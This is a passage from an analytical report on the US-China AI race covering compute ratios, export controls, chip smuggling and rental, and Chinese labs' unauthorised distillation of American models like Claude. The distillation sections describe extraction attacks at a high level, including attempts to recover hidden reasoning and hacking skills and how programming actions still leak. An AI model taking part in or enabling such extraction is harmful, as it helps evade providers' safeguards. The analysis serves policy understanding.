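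Nvidia's chips have also improved. Ahmed compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei's chip has half as much memory and reads it at about a fifth of the speed. In the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, it performs 2 quadrillion operations a second, whereas Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. Huawei can compensate by linking its weaker chips together, but it then needs many more of them.

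Software adds to the difficulty, since most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. DeepSeek had to postpone a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek is now converting its code to Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, Ahmed writes. The conversion is slow, but a company only has to do most of it once.

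### What the compute ratios count

80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The US total presumably includes the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan to American designs, so the advantage would shrink a great deal if those factories stopped.

The most cited ratio of American to Chinese compute is 16 to 1, from the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to ChinaTalk, IFP compares the compute available to the top American laboratories with that available to Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, which seems to be a looser description of IFP's figure.

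Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

Earlier estimates comparing the two countries were mostly lower. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave shares of 77 and 12 percent, or 6.4 to 1. Later that year Scott Alexander put the ratio at 10 to 1, and he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the advantage was growing. The American advantage has probably grown since 2024, but these estimates were made in different ways, so they don't reliably show by how much.

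According to RAND, Chinese models can compete with so little compute because even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with much less compute could therefore still do a large training run, but it would have less left for trying many approaches at once and for serving customers. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

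China makes a fiftieth as much AI computing power as America but has a ninth or a sixteenth as much to use, and most of the difference comes from American chips.

### How Chinese companies get American chips

Chinese developers buy some of their chips legally. In January 2026, Washington approved sales of the H200 under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory had to check every shipment before it left. The buyer had to screen its customers to prevent companies under American restrictions from using the chips remotely.

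Beijing's instruction to hold off buying the H200 suggests it will accept slower progress for a while in return for a stronger chip industry. But Chinese companies still needed chips, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

Smugglers also supply Chinese developers with chips. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of a made-up brand. It moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300, one of its most advanced chips, was found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

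Enforcing export controls can make a large difference. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, its government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The AI Futures Project complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, had a budget of only $200 million.

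Renting is Chinese developers' largest source of export-controlled chips. Until November 2026 the controls covered only the physical chips, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent time on them in another country. 80,000 Hours reports that Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle and that ByteDance runs a cluster of them in Norway. Most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, planning to train a model and fly home with it. They carried their training data in suitcases, each packed with 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

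American companies are short of chips, so they quickly buy whatever Nvidia can't sell to China. A moratorium on frontier training could leave Nvidia with chips to spare and a stronger reason to lobby for selling them to Chinese buyers.

### The tightening of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against remote access on 16 November, days after Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

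The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. That limit is equivalent to 750 H100s, at 16,000 points each. A server usually holds eight such chips, so the 300 servers in Malaysia would have had about 2,400, more than three times the limit.

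The rule treats subsidiaries according to their ultimate parent company and counts chips in linked data centres together. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, and does not cover weaker chips. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," President Trump said that day, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips*.

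Within two weeks, Nvidia responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to press reports cited in a Reuters article in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Ahmed cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

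Reuters also reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that American safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, much smaller model.

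Ahmed attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but the timing doesn't fit well. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave existing providers another 90 days. It may well delay GLM-5.5 further, but it can hardly be the main reason a model due that month was not ready.

Moonshot has more to lose, because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, and The Business Times quotes an estimate of mid-2027 for its next flagship, Kimi K4. A person with knowledge of the company said computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. These forecasts come from unnamed people and concern a rule that was only days old, and Moonshot was already looking for chips to rent in Europe, but they suggest how much a leading Chinese laboratory depends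 on American hardware. McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that China is becoming more reliant on American technology just to stay six to eight months behind.

### From chips to months

IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how AI capabilities have risen with compute in the past. The conversion depends on doublings. Going from one unit of compute to two improves a model about as much as going from eight to 16, so the lead grows with the number of times one has to double China's compute to reach America's. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings. Dividing 13 months by four makes each doubling worth 3.25 months:

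lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The measured lag is about half of 13 months, and IFP attributes the other 6.5 months to distillation. Under the formula, 6.5 months equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The formula assumes that both countries get the same capability from the same compute. ChinaTalk doubts the view, held by some, that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. It cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that laboratories with little compute have no particular reason to find better methods faster. American laboratories can run more experiments, and they can adopt Chinese methods once these are public.

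Ideas also travel from American developers to Chinese ones, as they did from o1 to R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. So the 13-month figure leaves out the help Chinese developers get from distillation, but still includes the help they get from American methods and from American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent. China would be further behind if it had to work entirely alone.

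The months in the formula are also American months, so they measure a lag and not a catch-up time.

The lead calculated from the formula depends most on which compute ratio is used. The AI Futures Project imagined China pooling its chips in a single national project with 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent. America would then have many more chips than China overall, but its leading company would have at most twice as many as China's project, so the two ratios would give very different leads.

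| American advantage | What it compares | Lead by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | Production of AI computing power (80,000 Hours) | 18 months |
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to top laboratories (IFP) | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | Compute in the two countries (Parrack) | 10 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory in each country (Parrack) | 6 months |
| 1.5 or 2 to 1 | Leading American company and a pooled Chinese project (AI Futures Project) | 2 or 3 months |

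The fourth row is a problem for IFP's argument. If a leading American laboratory has only 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, the formula predicts roughly the measured lag, without any need for distillation to explain it. The lower ratio is worth taking seriously because a model normally comes from one laboratory. But the ratio depends heavily on which Chinese laboratory is used for comparison, because ByteDance presumably has far more chips than Moonshot or DeepSeek, start-ups that have produced some of China's best models. The estimate of 13 months is reasonable, but it could be off by several months either way.

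The first row comes closest to showing what China could do with only its own chips. Chinese companies would keep the American chips they already have, so their lag would grow gradually towards 18 months as those chips aged.

Pooling the chips its companies already have is the cheapest way for China to narrow the gap, because it requires no new ones. The AI Futures Project expected pooling to begin in 2026, but Moonshot and Z.ai still seem to be finding their own compute. To pool chips, the government would have to take them from companies that use them to earn money.

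### Talent, electricity and data

People often say that China has an advantage in three other inputs, and Qian asks whether each would matter during a slowdown.

Of the claims about Chinese developers' resources, the one about talent is the strongest. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States.

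Qian replies that much of this talent works in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the country. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for testing ideas. They are also small. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

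Qian's figures show that most researchers who had already settled in America stayed, but not that new ones keep coming. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race but China might've found a shortcut* reports, citing Stanford University, that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. That would weaken American laboratories slowly, and Qian is probably right that it would make little difference within a slowdown of a year or two. The effect could be larger in a long halt. She says that researchers prefer American laboratories partly because they want to see progress at the frontier, and a moratorium would remove that attraction.

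The AI Futures Project argues that even a large advantage in talent would help little without compute to test ideas on. In its model, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster, so it says that a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". That seems too strong, because if smaller increases follow the same curve, four times as many researchers would still make progress almost twice as fast. But China does not have four times as many frontier researchers, and because of the compute shortage, those it has can run fewer experiments.

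China has an advantage in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. SAN reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as America did. The same article cites a forecast that American data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. That is less than a tenth of the capacity China added in 2025, though power stations don't run at full capacity all the time.

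Qian points out that China generates less electricity per person than the US and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither point weakens the case for China's power advantage very much, because a new data centre needs spare power, which China can add quickly. Her better argument is that electricity can't replace chips. Cheap power makes it affordable to run Huawei's less efficient chips, but a data centre without enough processors still can't train a larger model, however much power it has. The power advantage would become important once China could make chips in quantity, and by then American developers might be waiting for power stations.

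The argument that China has a data advantage rests on its size, surveillance and closed internet, which give Chinese organisations information that foreigners can't collect. Qian replies that this is mostly the wrong kind of data for pre-training. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content. Apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another, so Chinese and American laboratories pre-train largely on the same Western web pages.

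Pre-training also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share would rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent. Post-training needs examples written by experts and difficult tasks that software can mark. Records of what people bought or where they walked can't replace these. China's industry for producing such examples and tasks is at an early stage, so its laboratories still buy some of them.

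The shortage of reinforcement learning tasks is probably the easiest of China's shortages to fix, as Kevin Xu's argument implies. But every attempt at a task uses compute, so with more tasks and no more chips, Chinese developers would soon be limited by compute again.

### When Chinese factories could close the gap

Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking depend largely on how well the United States and its allies enforce their export controls. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. Alexander's guess that China would compete seriously on compute by about 2035 falls between the two.

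China could become independent in chips and still produce far fewer than the United States. Closing a 50-fold gap in production takes between five and six doublings, so if Chinese output doubled every year and American output stayed the same, China would draw level around 2032. If American output grew by half each year, it would take until about 2040, and if American output also doubled each year, China would never catch up. To double its output every year, China would have to overcome its shortages of lithography machines and memory.

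Analysts disagree about which of these paths is likely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected the gap in AI capability to widen as the controls took hold. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against the belief that America can "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research. They disagree more about the next ten years than the next two. China is unlikely to replace either ASML's machines or high-bandwidth memory by 2028, but ten years is long enough for a determined government to learn to make both.

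An American slowdown of a year or two would end before Chinese factories could close the gap in chipmaking. A slowdown lasting the many years that Lifland thinks safety may need might not. A long moratorium would also reduce American orders for chips, so American production would grow more slowly while China's kept rising. The AI Futures Project expects America to be ahead if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, but concedes that China will be in a strong position if this happens in the 2030s. Slowing down is meant to postpone this rapid self-improvement, but each year of delay brings it closer to the time when China can make its own chips.

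## How much of Chinese AI is adapted from American work

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, yet they trail by only about six months. A common explanation is that they adapt American work, whether by reading published papers, building on models that anyone may download, training on the answers of a competitor's model, or stealing a competitor's files. There is good evidence that Chinese developers have used American papers, open models and model answers, but much weaker evidence that theft has helped them. Nobody has measured precisely how much they have gained from any of these methods.

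### Papers, open models, purchases and theft

Chinese developers got the most important ideas from published research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and compute, the first reasoning models, and modern language models based on the Transformer (a neural network design). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is largely guesswork.

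A laboratory that borrows a method still has to get it working and then wait perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do their own research even when they can read about other people's results. American laboratories read Chinese papers too. Epoch AI therefore doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

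American open-weight models mattered most in the early years, when Meta's Llama was the standard open model and Chinese developers, like others, built on it. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Alibaba's Qwen had since become more popular than Llama. The best American models are closed, so Chinese developers now have little reason to start from an American model's parameters.

Chinese laboratories can also buy some of the same training material as American ones. ChinaTalk explains that frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments (collections of tasks that software can grade), and that the makers often sell these more widely and for far less some months later. If the price fell to a tenth, a laboratory that waited could train on the same material and spend the savings on something else. It is unclear how much Chinese laboratories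 buy this way.

Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that a valuable secret about training may be only a sentence long, and that people often carry such secrets between companies and countries. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent both brought home experience from the US, which is legal and normal.

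Toner also describes three thefts. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google while he worked there, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

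These cases show that American companies are vulnerable to theft, but not that any Chinese laboratory trained a model on what the thieves took. As Toner describes them, none involved the weights of a frontier model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal because the thief would have the whole model without paying to train it.

### Why distillation is cheap

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error. In reinforcement learning, most of a model's early attempts at a hard problem fail. Suppose it solves a problem once in 100 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) each time. The leader has to generate a million tokens to find one solution worth learning from. Once the leader's model can solve such problems reliably, a follower can get a worked solution from it in 10,000 tokens.

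The follower then trains its own model to imitate the solution. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a stronger model can also write new practice tasks, remove errors from training data, and grade the weaker model's work. Grading is especially useful for work that no simple program can check, such as a large program rewritten in another language. The stronger model also runs on its owner's chips, which leaves the follower's chips free for other work.

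A study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reported in the Hindustan Times, shows how much distillation can improve a model. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Because the examples came from DeepSeek's own model, this result is not evidence that DeepSeek learned from an American one.

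Epoch AI has collected results for several small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The small models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so both they and R1 were Chinese.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
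| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost almost two-thirds of it on AIME and more than half on GPQA. A single easy test can therefore make small copies look better than they are.

Distillation also leaves the follower a lot of work, because a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower still has to build those tasks and pay for the model's attempts at them. The White House has said that models built by unauthorised distillation fall short of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, and cites the hacking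 skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original in one field if its developer adds enough training there.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms of service. They mainly wanted its skills in programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

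A second report followed on 10 September. According to the Hindustan Times's account of it, five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names seven firms, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, and gives totals for four that add up to about 190 million.

| Developer | February report (Anthropic) | September report (Infobae) |
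|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |

In June, Anthropic had given two senators a much lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either the traffic surged in July or Anthropic had at first missed most of it. If it missed traffic then, the later totals may be too low as well.

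The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much a company learned. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. The companies may also have kept those answers for training. Alibaba's staff used Claude partly for engineering work, including research on model design and building the company's training systems.

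CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens, so CNAS argues that the amount of data was enormous even when divided among three companies. But the division was unequal. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax got 120 billion tokens or more, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning set. The February figures are therefore strong evidence against MiniMax but weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude. The September figures are stronger evidence against DeepSeek.

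The US government accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation in a White House memo in April. It named companies on 8 September, when the NSA, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation.

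The agencies said that DeepSeek had used distilled data to train R1 and that its claims about cheap training were therefore false. They also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The claim about K3 is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has published. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3, which left Moonshot time for some late fine-tuning at most. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that only one of the distillation cases it describes involved Fable or a similar model. That case was probably Zhipu's, since Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found it too well defended, and turned to an older model. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot, but they haven't published it.

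Some of the evidence for distillation comes from China. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) cites academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how Chinese researchers distil leading models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence because a model can learn such phrases from chatbot transcripts on the web.

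### Chinese denials and the Fudan critique

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September statement, Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation, asked Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", and accused it of seeking a monopoly. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the claims "still contested allegations". But much of Beijing's reply defends distillation in general, while the agencies' complaint was about unauthorised access. AI Under Heaven reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, had made the same defence in August, calling distillation a legitimate way to keep AI open to the whole world.

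Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used GPT models' outputs to build the models Alpaca and Vicuna, and nobody accused them of theft. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded about seven million pirated books.

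The comparison with Alpaca and Vicuna is weak because they were academic projects. Toner says people generally consider such work legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. The comparison with pirated books is harder to dismiss. But it concerns whether American companies are entitled to complain, and for a moratorium it matters more how much distillation helps Chinese developers.

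The Fudan critique concedes that distillation can be a shortcut, and that American restrictions could suddenly raise costs in the late stages of training and leave Chinese developers short of high-quality synthetic data. It predicts that the developers would respond by speeding up their own basic research.

American companies disagree with one another too. In July, Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. The signatories preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies to sweeping restrictions. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and publicly described using distillation throughout its training.

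### How many months distillation is worth

The best-known estimate, from IFP, is that distillation closes about 6.5 months of a 13-month US lead. ChinaTalk says IFP calibrated the estimate against "useful (albeit scarce)" evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Those experiments can support very different answers. Epoch AI calculated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to match the students that learned from R1. On GPQA, distillation had saved several times the compute. On MATH it had saved a hundred times or more. In the formula that turns compute into months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

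- a threefold saving is worth 3.25 × log₂(3) ≈ 5 months
- a hundredfold saving is worth 3.25 × log₂(100) ≈ 22 months

Epoch AI's Anson Ho therefore looked for examples that cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, partly thanks to distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

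Ho guesses that without distillation, a follower would need several times as much compute, but less than ten times as much. By the same formula, that saving amounts to roughly five to 11 months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months falls within this range, but the two estimates partly rest on the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Saif Khan's estimate is a little lower, at slightly less than three to six months. ChinaTalk's estimate, which covers all forms of drafting, is a little higher. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and says several other factors, including their own innovations, are at least as important.

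According to CNAS, nobody can do much better than guess, because a proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because they copied programming answers or because their developers concentrated on programming, which customers pay for.

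A range of three to 11 months seems fair. Within it, 6.5 months is a sensible middle value, although the evidence is far less precise than the decimal point implies. The true value could be below three months if the relevant compute ratio is the one between individual laboratories.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. They have also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that gave Chinese companies access to this reasoning. Anthropic now charges for requests even when Claude recognises them as distillation attempts and refuses them.

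Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and it may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be an early sign that the safeguards work.

Even so, a 90 percent cut in the September totals would leave about 19 million exchanges, more than the 16 million that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 percent cut would leave about two million. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. In July, before the autumn measures, Uren (2026) doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States could stop distillation.

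Hiding the reasoning protects a model best when the final answer reveals little, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is one number. It protects programming skills much less. When Claude works on a customer's program, its edits and commands have to reach the customer's computer, so the customer can see them. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese laboratory can collect these actions and run tests to see which code is worth training on. ChinaTalk also thinks Chinese developers have drafted most, and come closest to the Americans, in programming. Programming is the skill that matters most for automated AI research and hacking.

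Stopping most distillers may not be enough. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil that developer's model. Any company that manages to distil an American model could therefore help its competitors, particularly if it publishes its own model's parameters.

Toner warns that stricter measures would also affect American companies' legitimate customers, and that focusing narrowly on distillation could draw resources away from preventing theft. She recommends measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse.

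American companies have little legal protection against unauthorised distillation so far. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that American export controls did not cover it. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies were lobbying the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would identify and punish companies responsible for unauthorised distillation.

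### What Chinese developers have invented

Many of the best Chinese inventions make models cheaper to run. In a standard model, the attention mechanism compares each token with all the tokens before it. Doubling a text's length therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

DeepSeek has used two methods to reduce the memory and computation that attention requires. Multi-head Latent Attention compresses the information a model stores about earlier text, so it takes up less memory. DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a quick first step to pick out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model makes full comparisons only with those. If it picked 2,000 each time, a text of a million tokens would need about two billion full comparisons. Z.ai has also adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

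Moonshot developed a hybrid form of linear attention. Some layers replace the comparisons between tokens with a running summary, updated as each token arrives, so the work in those layers grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Chan says the design can handle up to a million tokens with much less compute and memory. DeepSeek also invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. This removes the need for a second network to predict how well the model will do.

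According to ChinaTalk, Chinese innovations spill over to American laboratories, but American innovations far outnumber them. The leading American laboratories rarely disclose how they build their models, so it is hard to say how much Chinese work those models contain.

It is easier to see who builds on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Chan. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor admitted this after developers found Kimi's name in Composer's responses. It said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. Fudan's critics cite this as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model, but Cursor had started from parameters that Moonshot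 published for others to use.

These inventions are good evidence that Chinese researchers can do original work, but weaker evidence that China could take the lead, because most of them make models more efficient. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised models without developing their underlying principles, and that China needs to work on the "intelligence ceiling".

### ByteDance's ban

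ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before it adopted a rule against copying closed models in 2023. Zhang Yiming imposed a wider ban in July 2026 because he doubted that copying could take the company past the leaders, but he may also have wanted to avoid angering the White House, as The Information reported. If that was his main reason, the ban is weaker evidence of how useful he thinks distillation is.

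There is some evidence that ByteDance's staff have followed the rules. The American agencies named six companies and Anthropic named seven, and ByteDance is on neither list. Some distillers go undetected, so this isn't proof, but the agencies and Anthropic had both been looking hard for offenders. ByteDance's absence from the lists makes it a more convincing example of a Chinese company getting close to the frontier without copying Claude's answers.

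Other Chinese developers may find it hard to follow ByteDance's example, because ByteDance has other revenue and can afford to offer weaker models for a while. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distil Claude "just to be fast", because chips and good data are scarce.

### What "largely adapted" can mean

The ideas behind Chinese AI come largely from American work. Chinese developers rely on the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, as developers everywhere do, and they would still be able to use these ideas under a US moratorium.

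The claim that Chinese companies have copied American models wholesale is mostly false. Distillation cannot copy a model's parameters, and there is no public evidence that any leading Chinese model uses stolen ones.

IFP's estimate also does not support another possible meaning of the phrase, that Chinese models owe most of their ability to American answers. At the recent American pace of 14 ECI points a year, 6.5 months of progress is about 7.6 points. Kimi K3 scored 27.3 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from June 2024. Distillation would therefore account for a little over a quarter of that difference, or almost half if we used 11 months instead. These calculations are rough and leave out everything Chinese developers learned from American papers and former employees.

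Losing a quarter of two years' progress would be a painful but one-time setback. If America's compute advantage then stayed the same, Chinese developers would remain about 13 months behind, by IFP's estimate.

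## How China regulates AI, and whether the rules slow its developers

China's own rules could also slow its AI developers. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it for forbidden content and file it with a regulator, which no American company has to do at home. Some people who favour an American slowdown therefore expect the rules to hold Chinese AI back. Regulators enforce them more actively than they used to, but the rules mainly govern what a model tells the public. No published Chinese rule appears to limit the size or capability of the models a company may train.

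### From recommendation feeds to artificial companions

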